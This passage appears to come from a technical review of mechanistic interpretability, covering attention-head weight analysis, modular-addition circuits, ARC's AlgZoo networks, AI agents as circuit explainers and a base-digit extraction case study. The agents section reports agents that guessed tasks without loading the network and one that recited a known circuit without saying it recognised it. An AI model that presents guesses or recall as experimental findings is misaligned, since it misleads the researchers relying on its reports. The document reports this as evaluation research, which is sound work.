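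The decoder head that contributed most to the right logits attended to the colour that should come next. Its value-output matrix turned that colour into a vector closely aligned with the colour's own unembedding vector, so this head copies colours. To learn how it selects the right colour, Tang and colleagues fixed the head's queries and used path patching to see which encoder heads supplied its keys. They found two that act in sequence. The first marks each letter with its position in the question (B is third), and the second passes that mark to the letter's colour (blue is third). The decoder head's queries also carry a position, taken from the definition of S. The first colour in the answer should come from position three, so the head attends to the colour marked "third", which is blue.

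Written as a program, this mechanism stores S as the positions (3, 1, 3), labels the colours in the question by position, and reads them off in the stored order. The program predicts what should happen if a position mark changes, which a list of heads does not. The team could steer the network's answers by editing activations in line with the program.

### Reading weights through the embeddings

The individual entries of W_QK and W_OV have no meaning of their own, because the residual stream has no preferred axes. They become readable when we multiply them by matrices that refer to tokens. Let W_E hold one token embedding per column, and let W_U, the unembedding, have one row per token. For a head that reads the embeddings directly, there are two tables to look at:

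W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E and W_U W_OV W_E

The query-key (QK) matrix has a row for each destination token and a column for each source token, and its entries are attention scores before division by √d. The output-value (OV) matrix has a row for each output token and a column for each source token, and its entries show how much full attention to the source token would raise the output token's logit. If the OV matrix's diagonal entries are much larger than the rest, the head copies whatever it attends to.

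A head in a later layer also reads what earlier heads have written, so its table has to follow the path. An induction head gets its keys from a previous-token head, which gives

W_Eᵀ W_QK(induction) W_OV(previous token) W_E

Suppose a network has three tokens, A, B and C, and a stream of six numbers. The embedding labels each token by putting a 1 in one of the first three entries. The previous-token head copies the preceding token's label into the last three entries. The induction head's W_QK compares the first three entries at the destination with the last three at the source and gives a scaled score of 5 if they match.

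If we read this head through the embeddings alone, the table is all zeros, and the head seems to ignore which tokens are present. If we read it through the previous-token head, the table has 5 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. In the text "A B C A", the final A gives a score of 5 to position 2, because the token there follows an A, and 0 to the other three positions. The softmax then puts e⁵ / (e⁵ + 3) ≈ 98% of the attention on position 2. If W_OV copies the first three entries to the output, the logit of B, the correct next token, rises most.

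### What a low-rank matrix passes on

For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each of these tables has 2.5 billion entries. The singular value decomposition is a shorter description, with at most 64 terms for a 64-dimensional head. For each term σuvᵀ of W_OV, the dot products of v with the token embeddings show which tokens the head responds to, and the dot products of u with the unembedding vectors show which logits it changes.

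Suppose the largest singular value is 4, and its two directions give these dot products:

| Source token | With v | Output token | With u |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.9 | is | 0.7 |
| cat | 0.8 | are | −0.7 |
| dogs | −0.9 | | |
| cats | −0.8 | | |

Full attention to "dogs" changes the logit of "are" by 4 × (−0.9) × (−0.7) = 2.52, and full attention to "dog" changes it by −2.52. This piece passes on whether the noun is singular or plural, but very little about which animal it is. If all the other singular values are close to zero, the same is true of the whole head.

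Flipping the signs of both directions, u and v, gives the same piece, so the sign of either one alone means nothing. If two singular values are equal, the individual directions are arbitrary too. For example, a matrix that copies a plane unchanged has two singular values of 1, and any two perpendicular directions in the plane would work equally well. The software returns one such pair, and someone who interprets each direction separately may find a distinction that isn't in the network.

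A direction with a large singular value can also have little effect on the output if the activations barely vary along it. If σ is 4 but the activations along v have a standard deviation of only 0.01, the resulting variation in the output has a standard deviation of 0.04. A direction with σ = 1 and a standard deviation of 2 has 50 times the effect.

### Why a large weight can be meaningless

Even an exact table of weights can suggest connections that play no useful role. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026), Turner, Wu and Batson trained a one-layer transformer with 4,096 tokens and a 256-dimensional residual stream. They replaced its MLP layer with transcoder features, then multiplied out the matrices to get the direct weight between every pair of units they could name (tokens, positions, features and logits).

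The largest direct weight from the token "IN" was to the logit for "utions", which never followed "IN" in the training data. Such weights arise because 4,096 token vectors can't all be perpendicular in 256 dimensions. For example, if three tokens are represented by evenly spaced unit vectors in a plane, each pair has a dot product of −0.5, even if the tokens are unrelated in the data. Turner and colleagues call such a connection an interference weight if it has no effect on the model's behaviour or makes it worse.

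To find these weights, they measured two things. A weight's helpfulness is how much the loss rises when they remove it. Its effectiveness is an estimate of how much it changes the output probabilities:

effectiveness = ½ × the average over the data of Var_p(a)

where a is the list of amounts that the weight adds to the logits, and the variance is weighted by the output probabilities p. If the weight affects a single token's logit, the variance is p(1 − p)a². Adding 3 to the logit of a token with a probability of 0.0001 gives an effectiveness of 0.00045. Adding only 1 to a token with a probability of 0.3 gives 0.105, over 200 times as much.

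By this measure, the weight from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the best weights from "IN". Plausible capitalised endings, such as "T" and "E", were at the top of the new ranking. Ranking by size alone worked well for a feature that responds to Chinese text, but for a feature that responds to the ends of French words, the largest weights were for Arabic tokens.

Weights can also be misleading when they cancel out. One feature was active almost only on line breaks within blocks of code, yet its largest positive weights came from token positions. A second route through the attention heads supplied nearly the opposite signal, so together the two added a roughly constant bias. The useful weights were mostly negative. Attention signalled the right kind of code, and the direct weights blocked the feature on tokens such as spaces.

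Removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised the loss by only about 0.01. But the expanded model has 331 million weights, compared with 2.9 million parameters in the original, so about 100 million remain. Filtering makes a single part easier to read, but it doesn't make the whole network readable.

Training a network to have few nonzero weights makes a larger share of them interpretable. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* used a language model to write a short description of when each weight matters, then tested the description on new data. This worked for 17% to 35% of nonzero weights in sparse transformers and 5% to 9% in dense ones, so most nonzero weights lacked a verified description even in the sparse models.

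### Modular addition

Modular addition is probably the best-known task for which researchers have read an algorithm from a trained network's weights. To add 9 and 5 modulo 12, we divide their sum by 12 and keep the remainder, which is 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers to do this modulo 113. Their main network had four attention heads, 512 neurons and no layer normalisation. Its neurons used the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and quickly memorised them, but took around 10,000 passes through the data to get the other pairs right. Researchers call this delay grokking.

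**The Fourier representation.** Any list of 113 numbers is the sum of a constant and 56 pairs of waves, cos(w_k a) and sin(w_k a), where a runs from 0 to 112 and

w_k = 2πk / 113

The Fourier transform takes the dot product of the list with each wave to find how much of that wave the list contains, so it is another change of axes. Nanda and colleagues applied it to each dimension of the embeddings, treating that dimension's values for the inputs 0 to 112 as one list. Only six of the 56 frequencies had a substantial size, and the rest of the network made significant use of five of them (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52).

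**The algorithm.** At a single frequency w, the embedding places each number a at the point (cos wa, sin wa) on a circle. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, which the network can do with these identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

sin(w(a + b)) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb

For each possible answer c, the output weights then compute

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos wc + sin(w(a + b)) sin wc

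This reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. On a 12-hour clock, w is 30°, so 9 and 5 are at 270° and 150°. The first two identities give a cosine of 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 and a sine of 0.866 + 0 = 0.866, which is the point at 60°, or 2 o'clock. The answer 2 scores 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, and the answer 3 scores 0.866.

With 113 numbers and only the slowest wave, the right answer would score 1 and the neighbouring answer 0.998. Using several frequencies widens this gap. If the five key frequencies have equal weight, the right answer scores 5, because all five cosines are 1, and the answer one step away scores −1.97.

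**Evidence from the weights.** Nanda and colleagues multiplied the MLP's output matrix by the unembedding to get a single matrix that maps neurons to logits. Its rank was almost exactly 10, with a cosine and a sine direction for each key frequency, and the remainder had less than 0.55% of the matrix's norm. If the network uses the algorithm, the neurons' activations, projected onto these directions, should follow cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)). These functions explained 93% to 98% of the variance in the projections. For frequency 14, the projection onto the cosine direction was 44.6 cos wa cos wb − 43.6 sin wa sin wb, which is very close to a multiple of cos(w(a + b)) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb.

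The team then ran ablations, removing parts of the activations or logits and measuring the loss on pairs outside the training set. Assigning equal probability to all 113 answers would give a loss of ln 113 ≈ 4.73.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 of the neurons with single-frequency formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the neurons' activations | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
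| Remove only those ten directions | 5.27 |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |

Removing any one key frequency from the logits raised the loss substantially, while removing any other frequency did no harm. These ablations edit the finished logits, so they show which frequencies matter for the answer but not how the network computes those logits. The tests on the neurons' activations are stronger evidence about the mechanism, but the formulas only describe what the neurons output. They don't explain how ReLU neurons produce a product of two cosines.

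The algorithm also helped explain grokking. When the team removed the key frequencies from the logits, the loss on the training pairs began to rise after about 1,400 training passes. The network had therefore begun to rely on the circuit about 8,000 passes before its performance on new pairs suddenly improved.

### How later work revised the account

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied addition modulo 59 and found signs of a second algorithm in a transformer whose attention weights were constant. They called the identity-based method the Clock and the new one the Pizza. The Pizza averages the two points on the circle instead of multiplying their coordinates. For 9 and 5 on the 12-hour clock, the average is (−0.433, −0.25). This point is half a unit from the centre, at 210°, halfway between the two angles. Doubling 210° gives 420°, which is the same as 60°,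 or 2 o'clock.

Opposite points such as 3 and 9 average to the centre, which has no angle, so this method should fail on them. Its logits follow

|cos(w(a − b) / 2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the constant-attention network, this formula explained 99% of the variance in its logits, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. Accuracy dropped to zero at particular values of a − b, as predicted. Overall accuracy rose from 32.8% with one circle to 91.4% with three, because pairs that are opposite on one circle usually aren't opposite on another.

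Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, explained how the neurons double the angle. At one frequency, the averaged point has some angle s, and each neuron outputs ReLU(cos(s + φ)), where φ is its own phase. It then writes to the logits with a phase of 2φ. If many neurons have evenly spread phases, their sum approximates

∫ ReLU(cos(s + φ)) cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(2s − wc)

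with φ running around the full circle. Since 2s = w(a + b), this is the required score for c. Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle to the area under the curve. In the trained network, the output phases were almost exactly twice the input phases (R² above 0.99) and roughly evenly spread, as the formula requires.

We can write ReLU(x) as x/2 + |x|/2. The x/2 part adds up to zero around the circle, so only the |x|/2 part affects the result, and another function with a similar symmetric part might also work. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) found that trained two-layer networks still performed perfectly when the researchers replaced ReLU with many other such functions, without retraining.

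*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) casts doubt on whether the Clock and the Pizza are really different. The researchers downloaded networks that Zhong and colleagues had labelled as one or the other, grouped the first-layer neurons by frequency, and ran principal component analysis on each group's inputs. In both networks, two components explained over 99% of the variance and formed the same disc, which is the shape produced by averaging points on a circle. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice.

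The evidence that the neurons' outputs contain cos(w(a + b)) still holds, but the explanation of how it gets there changes. The attention heads would add the two embeddings and leave the non-linear step to the neurons. The networks do behave differently, though, as Zhong and colleagues found that only the constant-attention network failed at particular values of a − b. If the neurons' inputs are equivalent, that difference probably arises later in the network.

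McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, describe the algorithm at a higher level. By the Chinese remainder theorem, a number's remainders modulo 7 and 13 determine its value modulo 91. If the remainders are 3 and 10, that value must be 10. The trained networks do something similar but less exact. Each frequency narrows the answer to a set of numbers that lie close together on its circle, and only the right answer is in all the sets.

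They also proved how many randomly chosen frequencies are enough. For a modulus of n, the right answer leads every other by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, if the number of frequencies m satisfies

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For n = 113, δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the right-hand side is 5.2, so six frequencies are enough. Making the modulus 100 times larger adds only about four. The proof assumes one frequency per neuron. This should be measured, because *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a single neuron trained on this task doesn't always settle on one frequency.

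An analyst who finds no pattern in a network's weights may be using the wrong axes. Networks trained to multiply modulo a prime are an example. Earlier researchers found that these networks seemed to use every frequency, which suggested a less interpretable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this result to their use of the Fourier transform for addition. Modulo 7, every nonzero number is a power of 3, so multiplying these numbers means adding exponents: 2 = 3² and 6 = 3³, so 2 × 6 = 3⁵ = 5. Arranging the inputs by exponent left only a few frequencies and showed that the network was doing addition.

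### What a complete explanation demands

Yip and colleagues point out that even in modular addition, earlier researchers could confirm what the MLP layer did only by running it on every input. They argue that a real explanation should take less work to check. *AlgZoo*, which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released in January 2026, applies a similar standard to tiny networks that ought to be easy to understand.

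The networks ARC has studied most are recurrent, meaning that they read a list one number at a time and update a hidden state h. Each must output the position of the second-largest number:

new h = ReLU(W_hh h + W_hi x), and after the last number, logits = W_oh h

For lists of two numbers, ARC built a perfect network by hand with two neurons. Its weights, listed row by row, are

W_hi = (1, −1), W_hh = [−1, 1; 1, −1], W_oh = [1, −1; −1, 1]

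For the input (1, 3), it computes:

| Step | Before ReLU | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read 1 | (1, −1) | h = (1, 0) |
| Read 3 | (−1, 1) + (3, −3) = (2, −2) | h = (2, 0) |
| Output | | logits (2, −2) |

The first logit is higher, so the network picks position 0. This is correct because the second-largest of two numbers is the smaller one. We can also prove that the network always works. For any input (x₀, x₁), the values before the second ReLU and the final logits are both (x₁ − x₀, x₀ − x₁). The first logit is larger exactly when x₀ is smaller than x₁.

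A trained network with the same ten parameters makes an error on about one in 13,000 inputs. To explain this, ARC split the plane of inputs into six regions, in each of which the difference between the logits is a weighted difference of x₀ and x₁. In four regions, the weights guarantee the right answer. In the other two, the two weights are equal only to within about one part in 2,048, so the network gives the wrong answer for inputs in a thin wedge. The wedge covers about 1 / (2π × 2,048) of the plane, or 1 in 13,000.

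**Estimating accuracy from structure.** ARC counts this as an explanation because it predicts the network's accuracy from its weights, without testing sample inputs. One way to judge such an estimate is to compare it with random sampling that uses the same amount of computation. ARC's *Competing with sampling* explains that the goal of being at least as accurate as sampling has guided its recent research. For a network with 95.3% accuracy, 1,000 random inputs give an estimate with a standard error of 0.67 percentage points, so an estimate from structure should be at least that accurate with the computation of 1,000 runs. An estimate could be close by luck on one network, so ARC averages the error over copies of the network with noise added to the weights.

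**Counting surprise.** A stricter test adds up, in bits, the coincidences that the explanation leaves unexplained. A check that could equally have gone either way counts as one bit. For the ten-parameter network, ARC checked the signs of ten weights and the sizes of four (14 bits), compared the two weights in four regions (4 bits), and found near-equality to one part in 2¹¹ in two regions (22 bits), for a total of 40 bits. ARC considers a network fully understood if the total is no more than the amount of selection that training applied, and thinks 40 bits plausibly meets this standard.

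Checking every region doesn't work for longer lists, because the number of regions can grow exponentially with each number the network reads.

| Parameters | Neurons, list length | Accuracy | ARC's understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2, 2 | Over 99.99% | Full |
| 32 | 4, 3 | 98.5% | More or less full |
| 432 | 16, 10 | 95.3% | Partial |

For the 32-parameter network, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. In the 432-parameter network, it found some neurons with clear roles. Neuron 2 holds the largest number seen before the latest one (or zero if none was positive), and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds that maximum (or zero if it doesn't). As the network reads 2, 5 and 3, the values of these two neurons should be (0, 2), then (2, 3), then (5, 0).

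Other neurons compute the maximum with one number left out. When the largest number is left out, the result is the second-largest. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that gets 99% right, but it needs 22 neurons, and ARC couldn't match most of the trained network's 16 neurons to them. Eleven of the 16 remained largely unexplained. Small errors in the approximations also add up.

The partial account names parts, gives formulas for them and leads to a working program, which would satisfy many readers of a circuit paper. But it doesn't explain why the trained network is right 95.3% of the time, rather than 90% or 99%. ARC challenged other researchers to match sampling on this network. About six months later, Jacob Hilton of ARC couldn't recall any work on these networks beyond partial analyses in the comments on the original post. Leaving aside ARC's own broader research, he described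 the progress as "fairly marginal".

### AI agents as circuit explainers

Interpreting each part takes people a lot of time, so researchers have started giving the job to AI agents. In June 2026, Khan and colleagues tested an agent called HyVE on 84 small transformers from InterpBench, whose circuits are known in advance. HyVE receives the circuit's 1 to 10 parts and example inputs and outputs. For each part, it writes code to observe the activations, proposes a role, and designs an intervention to test it, with up to three attempts. It then gives each part one of five tags, such as "indicator" for an MLP layer that detects the token "x", and describes the overall task.

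| Model running HyVE | Right tags | Description score (0 to 1) | Right task | Code that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The tags are easier than they look, because giving every part the most common tag would score 44%. The descriptions are a better measure of understanding, and none of the models scored above 0.6 on them. Stronger models have come out since, so agents may do better now.

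The three stronger models usually proposed roles that fitted their observations, but had most of their trouble testing those roles. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but almost half of its code failed to run, often because of array shape errors. Claude Sonnet's code nearly always ran, but its tests were weaker. One agent claimed that an MLP layer combined information from earlier tokens to detect spam, then ran an ablation that didn't test whether the layer used earlier tokens.

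A right answer also doesn't show that the agent ran the experiments. When Khan and colleagues removed HyVE's testing stage, the share of correctly described tasks fell by only 1 to 14 percentage points, depending on the model. They also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without HyVE's fixed steps. It identified as many tasks as HyVE did with the same model, but intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In four of the others, it never loaded the network and guessed the task from the examples.

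The team also tried HyVE on a ten-part circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, a naturally trained model. Human judges rated 8 of Claude Sonnet's descriptions correct, 6 of GPT-5.4's and 1 of Gemini's. Gemini often treated a part as a cause of the answer because the part's activations correlated with the answer, although interventions showed little effect. This is the same mistake as assuming that a model uses information because it can be decoded.

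An agent tested on a published circuit may also remember the answer instead of working it out. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, from March 2026, tested an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 on six circuits from earlier papers. Claude and GPT-5 could both recite the indirect-object circuit from memory. Claude's explanations rarely used the original paper's vocabulary, and it didn't mention that it recognised the task, so a reader could easily have missed that it already knew the circuit.

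To test whether the agent was only reciting from memory, the researchers mixed its experimental results with randomly shuffled ones. Its accuracy changed little until the shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, then fell sharply. The drop shows that the agent was using the evidence at least partly. Its stable accuracy below 70% could be due to either memory or an ability to draw correct conclusions from noisy results.

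The published answers are not always reliable either. One head in Pythia-160M had the label "previous-token head", but on 150 ordinary texts, it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. An agent that reported this accurately would lose marks for disagreeing with the paper.

The same researchers proposed a check that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their query-key or value-output weights should hardly change the network's output. They used the size of this change as the distance between two heads, and scored each grouping from −1 to 1 by whether heads were closer to their own group than to others. On the indirect-object task, the published groups scored 0.21, random groups −0.28, and the agent's groups 0.03 on average. On a task about coloured objects, the published groups scored only 0.02. The score measures only the grouping, since an agent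 could group two heads correctly and describe both wrongly.

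## A complete case: extracting a digit in another number base

Darade and Thorat applied most of the steps described so far to a small network, from choosing a behaviour to searching for a circuit. The network takes a number N, a base B and a position D, and has to output the digit at position D when N is written in base B. Positions count from the right, starting at 0. In base 16, for example, 300 is 1 × 256 + 2 × 16 + 12, so its digits at positions 0, 1 and 2 are 12, 2 and 1.

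A one-line formula gives the answer:

digit = ⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and "mod" is short for modulo. The formula suggests an algorithm with four stages, shown here for the digit of 300 at position 1 in base 16:

| Stage | Value |
|---|---|
| B^D | 16 |
| N / B^D | 18.75 |
| ⌊N / B^D⌋ | 18 |
| ⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B | 2 |

The study asks whether the network computes these values in turn and passes them on.

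### The networks and their accuracy

Each prompt labels its three fields, as in "N 300 B 16 D 1 O", where O marks the start of the answer. The network then writes the digit as two decimal characters, here 02. It is a transformer with 10 layers, 12 heads per layer, a 384-dimensional residual stream and about 18 million weights. Darade and Thorat trained it from three seeds on prompts with the fields in all six possible orders. They ran nearly all their tests with the order N, B, D.

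The networks reached 99.83% accuracy on unseen combinations of number and base. For comparison, a network that always answers 00 would get about a third right, because the questions for each number include one position beyond its leading digit, where the answer is 00.

An accuracy of 99.83% rules out a plain lookup table, but it doesn't show that the networks learned to divide. When the test set includes 300 in base 16, the training data will usually include 299 and 301 for the same base. The digit at position 1 is 2 for every number from 288 to 303, so a network could often answer by interpolating between neighbours. A harder test would hold out long runs of consecutive numbers for a given base.

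### What the probes found

Linear probes predicted the value at each of the four stages from the residual stream, at every relevant token and layer. The most informative token to probe is the one that holds the value of D (the "1" in "D 1"). Because the fields come in the order N, B, D, it is the only token before the answer that can attend to all three values, so a staged algorithm that ran within the prompt would have to finish there.

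Training made B^D easier to decode at this token in the early layers and refined the quotients in later layers. The final digit became decodable late, at the output positions. A staged algorithm would produce the values in this order. A linear model on the raw values of N, B and D explained much less of the variance, so it is more plausible that the network computed the intermediate values.

Untrained networks weaken this evidence, because some of the values were already highly decodable before training. Darade and Thorat report the benefit of training as a percentage of the variance that the untrained network left unexplained:

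gain = 100 × (R² trained − R² untrained) / (1 − R² untrained)

Their results imply that the untrained networks already had an R² of about 0.94 for the quotient at layer 2. A rise from there to 0.98 would count as a 67% gain. The formula also sets negative gains to zero, although training lowered the average R² by as much as 0.08 for some combinations of value, token and layer.

The raw-input baseline is too weak because it has only three inputs, while each probe has 384. It also can't represent interactions between its inputs, such as using N only at position 0. The quotient N / B^D equals N at position 0 and is usually much smaller at higher positions. Over all the base-16 questions, a rule that predicts N at position 0 and a constant 12 everywhere else explains 99.7% of the variance in the quotient without dividing anything. In base 2, the best such rule explains about 76%. A high R² for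 the quotient is therefore poor evidence of division. Scoring the probes separately at each position would remove this shortcut.

The probes' training and test sets could also share numbers and bases. Each seed's probe data had 1,000 combinations of number and base, with several questions about each, and the researchers shuffled the questions individually into five folds. If a combination has four questions and one is in the test fold, the chance that the other three are all there too is about 0.2³, or under 1%. The problem is worse for B^D because the data included only ten bases, so B^D took a few dozen values, each shared by many questions, sometimes 100 or more. A probe with 384 weights could learn a separate value for each combination of base and position.

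How much this inflated the scores is unknown. Keeping related items together barely changed the results in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, as we saw earlier. But in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), ordinary folds gave probes nearly perfect scores even on a control designed to contain nothing of interest, because identical activations were in both the training and test sets. Keeping duplicates in the same fold fixed this. The equivalent fix for the base-digit probes is to hold out whole bases. A control task could also assign a random number to each combination of base and position.

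The study used ordinary least-squares probes, which Emneby and colleagues found can point along directions with almost no effect on the output. Its interventions don't depend on the probes being right, because they replaced everything that the output positions read from the D token. If the study had instead edited activations along the probes' directions, this weakness would have been a serious problem.

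### What the output positions read from the D token

In their first intervention, Darade and Thorat blocked attention from the output positions to the D token, first in layer 0, then in layers 0 and 1, and so on up to layer 9. They then repeated the sweep starting from layer 9. The early layers mattered most. In a five-layer version of the network, trained from one seed, blocking this attention in the first two layers cut accuracy from 99.89% to 64.46%.

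The timing already counts against the staged algorithm. The output positions read from the D token in layer 1, after only one layer of processing there, but the probes decoded the quotients more accurately in later layers. However, blocking attention is a crude edit. If a head gives the D token 60% of its attention and two other tokens 30% and 10%, blocking attention to D raises the others to 75% and 25%. The head then also writes more of what it reads from those two tokens, which could cause some of the damage.

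Patching avoids the problem by replacing the information instead of removing it. The researchers ran a second prompt, called the donor, and gave the output positions the keys and values from the donor's D token, leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. They first patched only layer 1, using donors with the same N and B but a different D. In the five-layer network, 63.43% of the patched answers matched the donor's, 21.42% stayed the same, and the remaining 15% matched neither. Layer 1 therefore carried much, but not all, of the information about D.

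The most informative experiment patched every layer at once, with donors that differed in only one of the three inputs. Suppose the original prompt asks for the digit of 300 at position 1 in base 16, where the answer is 2, and the donor asks for the same digit of 255, where the answer is 15. If the output positions rely on a quotient from the D token, they will receive 15.94 instead of 18.75, and the answer should change to 15. If they use the D token only to learn which digit position the prompt asks for, the answer should stay 2.

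| Donor differs in | Prediction if the D token supplies the quotient | Prediction if it supplies only D | Donor's answer, five-layer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | Answer changes | No change | 0.00% |
| B | Answer changes | No change | 0.00% |
| D | Donor's answer | Donor's answer | 99.87% |

The 10-layer networks behaved the same way. Only donors with a different D changed the answer, and in 99.84% of those cases the network gave the donor's answer.

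This test is strong because the two hypotheses predict different answers, each donor's answer differs from the original, and the patch covers all the layers. The D token also comes directly before the output positions, so no token in between could carry its influence to the first answer digit. In these networks, the quotient can be decoded at the D token, but the output positions don't need it.

Some weaker kinds of use remain possible. The patch left N's and B's own tokens unchanged, so if the output positions had a second source of information about N, it could have preserved the answer. The study also scored whole answers instead of logit differences, so it could have missed an effect that reduced the right answer's lead without changing the answer.

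The patches also can't rule out another algorithm that works within the prompt. The fields come in the order N, B, D, so B's tokens can attend to N, and the model could compute all the digits of N in base B there. The output positions would then use D only to select one of them. This algorithm would give the same results as in the table, because neither N nor B would have to pass through the D token.

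Varying the field order in the training data may have made the staged algorithm harder to learn. The D token can attend to both N and B only when D is the last field, which happens in two of the six orders. In the other four, it can't compute the quotient. The output positions follow all three fields in every order, so the network can always combine the values there. Training new networks on the order N, B, D alone would show whether the result depends on varying the order.

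Late combination can develop without shuffled fields, though. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) studied how Llama-3-8B answers sums such as 42 + 20 − 15 in one step. They prevented tokens from sharing information about a particular sum for nearly half of the layers, then let the last token read from the others in only two layers. On sums of the form A + B + C, this restricted model still correctly answered 99.5% of the sums the full model got right, so it did not need to compute A + B at an earlier token.

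Transformers do sometimes use the intermediate values that probes can decode. *Identifying latent algorithms in Transformers via RASP* probed transformers for the intermediate steps of programs that solve their tasks. For several algorithms the steps were decodable, and interventions showed that the probed subspaces were crucial for high accuracy.

### The circuit search

Darade and Thorat then searched for the attention routes that carry N, B and D to the answer. They worked backwards from the output positions, blocking attention from one token to another in layer 0, then layers 0 and 1, and so on. They kept a route if the first drop in accuracy was more than 2 percentage points, and continued adding layers while each caused a further drop of more than a fifth of the first. The search stopped after two layers in a row failed this test. They then traced back from each token they had kept,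 treating it as a new destination.

The resulting circuits kept 20.25% of the layer-level connections and got 93.40% of answers right when the researchers blocked the other routes. N, B and D mostly reached the output positions separately, which counts against both the staged algorithm and conversion at B's tokens. The researchers found the circuits on validation data and tested them on separate test data.

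The error rate rose from 0.17% to 6.60%, about 39 times as high, which makes the accuracy of 93.40% less impressive. The search blocked routes one at a time, so it could have discarded two routes that back each other up. It also kept every layer from 0 to the last useful one, including any that weren't needed. Darade and Thorat say that the circuit may be neither minimal nor unique.

They didn't compare the circuit with random circuits. All six of the random-baseline tests that Bayat Makou and colleagues ran were significant, but the margin can be small. In *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), a six-head circuit from a particle-physics network scored an AUROC of 0.953, while random sets of six heads averaged 0.869. Eight of the 200 random sets did at least as well as the circuit, which gives p = 9/201, or 0.045. For the base-digit network, random circuits should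 consist of complete paths from the prompt to the output, as in the tests by Shi and colleagues, because a random set of disconnected routes would be too easy to beat.

The largest omission is the MLP layers, which hold about two-thirds of the weights in the network's layers. The search left all of them running. The circuit therefore shows where information travels, but most of the arithmetic could take place in parts the search never tested.

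### What three seeds can support

The circuits from the three seeds were very similar. Of the 18 token-to-token routes that appeared in any of them, 17 appeared in all three. Three circuits of this size chosen at random from the 55 possible routes would have only about 5% of their combined routes in common.

Three out of three seeds is weak evidence, though, about how often training produces a circuit. The study's 95% confidence intervals are also too narrow. They come from resampling the three seeds with replacement, and 1/27 of the resamples (3.7%) contain only the seed with the lowest value. Since that is more than the 2.5% cut off at each end, the interval runs from the lowest value to the highest. Such a range contains the median of all possible training runs only 75% of the time. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014) warns that intervals made this way are too short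 in small samples, and Darade and Thorat describe theirs as summaries of the variation between seeds.

Networks that perform equally well can differ more than these three did. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) compared ten training runs of the language model Pythia-160M. The best single head carried the answer on 99.4% of prompts in one run and 23.6% in another. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) found that a simplified transformer's starting weights determined which of several possible circuits it learned, with sharp boundaries between the outcomes. Three seeds could all fall on the same side of a boundary and produce the same circuit.

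### The next experiment

The study shows that N, B and D arrive at the output positions largely separately, but not how those positions combine them. Before investigating that, it would help to patch the other routes in the same way, since Darade and Thorat patched only the one from the D token. Donors that differ only in N would separate the two remaining accounts:

| Tokens patched | If N and B arrive separately | If B's tokens convert N |
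|---|---|---|
| N's | Donor's answer | No change |
| B's | No change | Donor's answer |

If N and B do arrive separately, the next step is to look for the quotient at the output positions. Distributed alignment search could learn directions for ⌊N / B^D⌋ there, and swapping the quotient between prompts with different bases would be a demanding test. For example, 300 in base 16 at position 1 has quotient 18 and answer 2, while 352 in base 10 at position 1 has quotient 35 and answer 5. If the network uses the quotient and then takes the remainder, putting the second quotient into the first prompt should change the answer to 35 mod 16 = 3, which neither prompt would give by itself. The usual checks on unseen pairs and an untrained network would apply.

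If the exchange fails, the network may never form the quotient. At position 0 the answer is N mod B, which repeats every B numbers, so the network might represent N with waves, as the modular addition networks do. At position D the answer repeats every B^(D+1) numbers. An analyst could vary N and look for waves of these lengths in the output positions' neurons, especially in layers before the answer is decodable. The analyst could then remove the waves to see whether accuracy falls.

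A smaller network would make all of this easier. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) describes a method that rewrites a trained transformer, including its MLP layers, as a program and then removes unnecessary lines. For the task of finding the most frequent character in a string, the first draft of the program had 56 lines for a one-layer network with four heads and 16,201,616 lines for a four-layer one, although both were reduced to three lines. The first draft for a ten-layer network with 12 heads per layer would be far longer. It would be better to find the smallest network that still solves the base-digit task and train it from at least ten seeds, half of them with the fields in a fixed order.
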